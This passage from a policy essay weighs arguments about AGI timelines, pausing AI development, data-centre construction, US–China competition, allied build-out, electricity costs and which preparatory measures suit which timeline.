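Getting every leading developer to agree may be harder still. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle even to slow its own technology, let alone coordinate with its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote it.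 A slowdown agreed among the leading developers could protect Anthropic's lead. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

### Whether faster building brings AGI closer

People who want AI development to slow down worry that a programme to prepare for AGI will also help companies build it sooner. How much it would help depends on how much compute AGI needs. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough. At $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $100 billion buys about 2.3 GW, almost exactly the capacity Fairwater Wisconsin should have in May 2028. If he is right, a cluster big enough for AGI is already under construction, and more sites would matter mainly for running AGI widely and for training superintelligence.

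Additional sites could bring AGI forward if it needs the extra capacity. Suppose a building programme makes the infrastructure ready a year earlier, but also brings forward by a year any AGI that would have arrived after 2027. Under the Metaculus forecast, the probability that AGI arrives before the 50 GW threshold is reached would fall from 35% to 30%. If the date of AGI stayed the same, it would fall to 23%.

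Security would get worse in this example. The task force working on RAND's highest security level wants companies to have that option by 2028 or 2029. Metaculus gives a 42% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and shifting the forecast a year earlier would raise this to 51%. New power lines would not speed up the design of secure chips. Sites approved in 2027 would open too late to bring AGI forward by a full year before 2030, so the true effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

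Supporters of construction can reply that companies could use new chips for purposes other than making models more capable. Anthropic distinguished between training, which needs a few enormous sites, and inference, which can use many smaller ones around the country. A government could choose to speed up only the inference sites. But companies can also use the chips in those sites for experiments, so the policy would work only with some limit on capability research, such as the 15% cap on compute that Larsen and Dean propose.

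This distinction also helps reconcile Anthropic's 2025 request for faster construction with Amodei's 2026 call for a slower pace. A company could consistently want more chips for its customers and for safety research while improving its models more slowly. The slower pace is harder to reconcile with the 2025 plan for 5 GW training sites, since Anthropic wanted those specifically to train the most capable models.

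### Whether restraint moves development abroad

Opponents of restraint usually argue that AI development will move elsewhere. This argument is strongest against limits on construction in one country. If American counties refuse data centres, American companies can build abroad, as OpenAI plans to do in the United Arab Emirates. But a limit on what American companies may train could apply wherever they build. The US government can also restrict exports of the chips that a foreign site would need.

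An American pause would leave Chinese companies free to continue. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are and how fast they could catch up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China had 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and that in 2026 it will make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as the United States. But Graylin, in the Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. If so, the United States could lose its lead in models by pausing for a year, even while keeping its lead in chips.

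Graylin rejects the claim that China would race ahead if America slowed down. China regulates its AI industry heavily, is building far less infrastructure, and requires its companies to get approval before they buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This is good evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI above all else, but much weaker evidence that it would slow down further during an American pause, when catching up would be easier than ever. That is presumably why the AI Futures Project wants an international agreement to follow the pause.

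Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a related argument about safety. They think a close race would tempt democracies to cut corners, while a clear lead would leave them more time to be careful. But a lead gives developers more time for safety only if they slow down, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't say how a government would make companies do that.

### If AGI is decades away

People who think AGI is far off object that urgent preparation could waste money and harm a technology that is still developing. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If AGI comes early and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe. If it comes in 2050, the government will have paid early for testing facilities and expert staff, which are useful anyway. But hasty regulation can also do harm that is difficult to see, by favouring large companies that can afford to comply, discouraging open research and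 preventing people from using AI for defence.

A simple calculation shows how much the forecast matters. Let the cost of preparing be C, the harm from being unprepared be L, and the probability that preparation prevents the harm be p. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or L ÷ C > 1 ÷ p

For sites approved in 2027, p is at most 7% using the Metaculus forecast and at most 1.3% using the expert panel's. To justify the spending, the harm would therefore have to be at least 14 times the cost in the first case and 77 times in the second. Someone who thinks unpreparedness could be catastrophic will accept either figure. Sarma and colleagues see this as a weakness of the argument, because a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any spending.

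One suggestion is to look for measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, which makes the disagreement about dates less important. This works well for testing and expert staff, but less well for a pause, which can't be partly in force while people wait to find out who was right.

### Stranded investment and household bills

Another objection is that demand for AI might collapse and leave equipment unused. McKinsey's *Powering AI* considers this unlikely for electricity and expects a shortage by 2030. The country has about 40 GW of spare on-demand generation and about 100 GW of committed new capacity. Retirements of old plants will remove 50 to 75 GW, leaving 65 to 90 GW. Demand should grow by about 120 GW, which would create a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW.

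McKinsey adds that other customers could use the new power plants if AI companies didn't. The fibre-optic cables laid around 2000, by contrast, could only carry data. But most of the money goes into chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that computing equipment accounts for 80% of the cost of a data centre, and say that operators replace it every three to six years. At that share, equipment would account for about $176 billion of the $220 billion for a 5 GW site. Unlike the power plants, the chips would lose most of their value if demand collapsed.

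Private investors would take most of that loss unless the government had guaranteed their loans. Anthropic proposed loans and loan guarantees for makers of turbines and grid components, whose products other customers would need anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose spending public money on data centres because the industry is already so profitable. They modelled a 100 MW American data centre and found that a one-year delay cost it far more than most of the taxes and tariffs that governments debate.

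| Change | Loss of value over the data centre's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |

The delay costs much less than the roughly $2.4 billion the site would earn in a year, because the owner receives most of that money later instead of losing it. These figures rest on many assumptions, and the authors trust the general pattern more than any one number. By these estimates, a company could pay twice as much for electricity and still be better off if it got power a year sooner.

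Governments could therefore protect household bills by offering data centres faster connections on condition that they pay for all the power plants and lines they need. Many companies would probably accept. Charging them also discourages speculative requests. After American Electric Power introduced a special tariff for large users in Ohio, their requests fell from 30 GW to 5.6 GW, according to McKinsey. CNAS's proposal to give AI priority over other users would instead force households and factories to use less electricity or pay more for it.

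### Whether AI is a race with a finish line

Graylin also objects to the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins. He expects AI to keep improving with no final threshold, and rivals to copy each advance. He compares this to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years. He thinks countries gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model, and cites reports that American forces planned operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model because military certification of newer ones took so long.

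This is a good argument against treating any single date as decisive, but a weaker one against building infrastructure. Using AI throughout an economy takes many chips for inference, so a country that wants wide adoption needs data centres too. It may need them more than a country that only wants to train the first AGI.

Graylin also doesn't explain what happens if AI speeds up AI research. When progress is steady, a country that is three months behind today will still be three months behind next year. If the leader's research doubled in speed and its rival's didn't, the gap would grow by a year's worth of progress every year. Copying and distillation would narrow it. A small lead could therefore become a lasting one, depending on how much AI speeds up research and how well companies protect their models, both of which are still uncertain.

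### Sharing the build-out with allies

The United States could also share construction with its allies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies that would speed up approval of each other's investments, secure supplies of minerals and equipment, and cooperate on AI security. They argue that the American grid may not support, and voters may not accept, much more construction at home, and that allies have spare land, energy and capital. They also note that the Gulf states build quickly but are exposed to war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

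Most allies would have to build faster for this to work. The table shows estimates of how long a major operator takes to get a large data centre from approval to first operation, not counting the initial land permits. The last column applies them to a site approved in January 2027.

| Country | Months | First operation |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (before the war) | 22 | November 2028 |
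| United States | 24 | January 2029 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | November 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 | May 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | July 2030 |

All of these dates fall before November 2030, the October Metaculus median for AGI, so allied sites could be ready if AGI arrives around then. But the sites would be small. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

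A coalition would also make model weights harder to protect. To run a model in Germany, a developer has to put a copy of its weights there, which gives thieves another site to attack. The most sensitive training could stay at a few heavily protected American sites while allies ran less dangerous models. Aschenbrenner was willing to put data centres in close democratic allies, but he wanted the United States to rely on countries such as Japan and South Korea mainly for chip factories.

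Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to build a larger share of the world's AI infrastructure without speeding up construction overall. That is possible if chip supply is the main limit, because a site built faster in Finland would then use chips that would have gone elsewhere. If electricity is the main limit, the same site would add to the world's total computing power and could bring AGI sooner.

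### Which measures to take under which timeline

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into those that are useful whenever AGI arrives and those that make sense only if it arrives at certain times. They would base security rules on what models can demonstrably do, and plan for the earlier of the plausible timelines. Support for workers could wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments would need to prepare the programmes in advance. The table applies this approach to the measures discussed so far.

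| When AGI arrives | Measures that pay |
|---|---|
| Any date | Testing models before release; expert staff; replacing vulnerable encryption; tools that protect weights; deposits and tariffs for large electricity users; flexible grid connections; talks with China on safety |
| By about 2028 | An immediate industry-wide pause; giving AI priority for existing electricity |
| About 2029 to the mid-2030s | Fast approval of very large training sites; building the highest level of security into them |
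| Mid-2030s or later | New nuclear supply chains for AI; waiting for effects on jobs before planning support |

New transmission lines will probably come too late if AGI arrives before 2037, but they are worth building anyway because the country needs them for other purposes. A later pause in AI development could still be useful if AGI arrives in the 2030s. Pausing now would delay the benefits of AI and do little for safety if AGI arrives in 2050, because researchers would be studying systems quite unlike the dangerous ones.

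A government that is unsure when AGI will arrive can decide in advance what evidence would make it revise its timeline. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should abandon longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If that share kept rising at the same rate, it would pass 50% around February 2027. Anthropic's measure isn't identical to the one Sarma and colleagues propose, but AI could reach their threshold within months. Sarma and colleagues advise against tying an automatic response to any such threshold, because people will dispute whether AI has crossed it and the right response will depend on the circumstances.

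Governments could prepare for a pause in AI development for far less money than a pause would cost. The AI Futures Project has published a plan for verifying an international agreement, and governments could start developing ways to monitor large data centres before they decide whether to seek such an agreement. They will have spent little if AGI turns out to be decades away, but if it arrives in 2027, a pause will be much harder to negotiate without some way to check that the other side has stopped.
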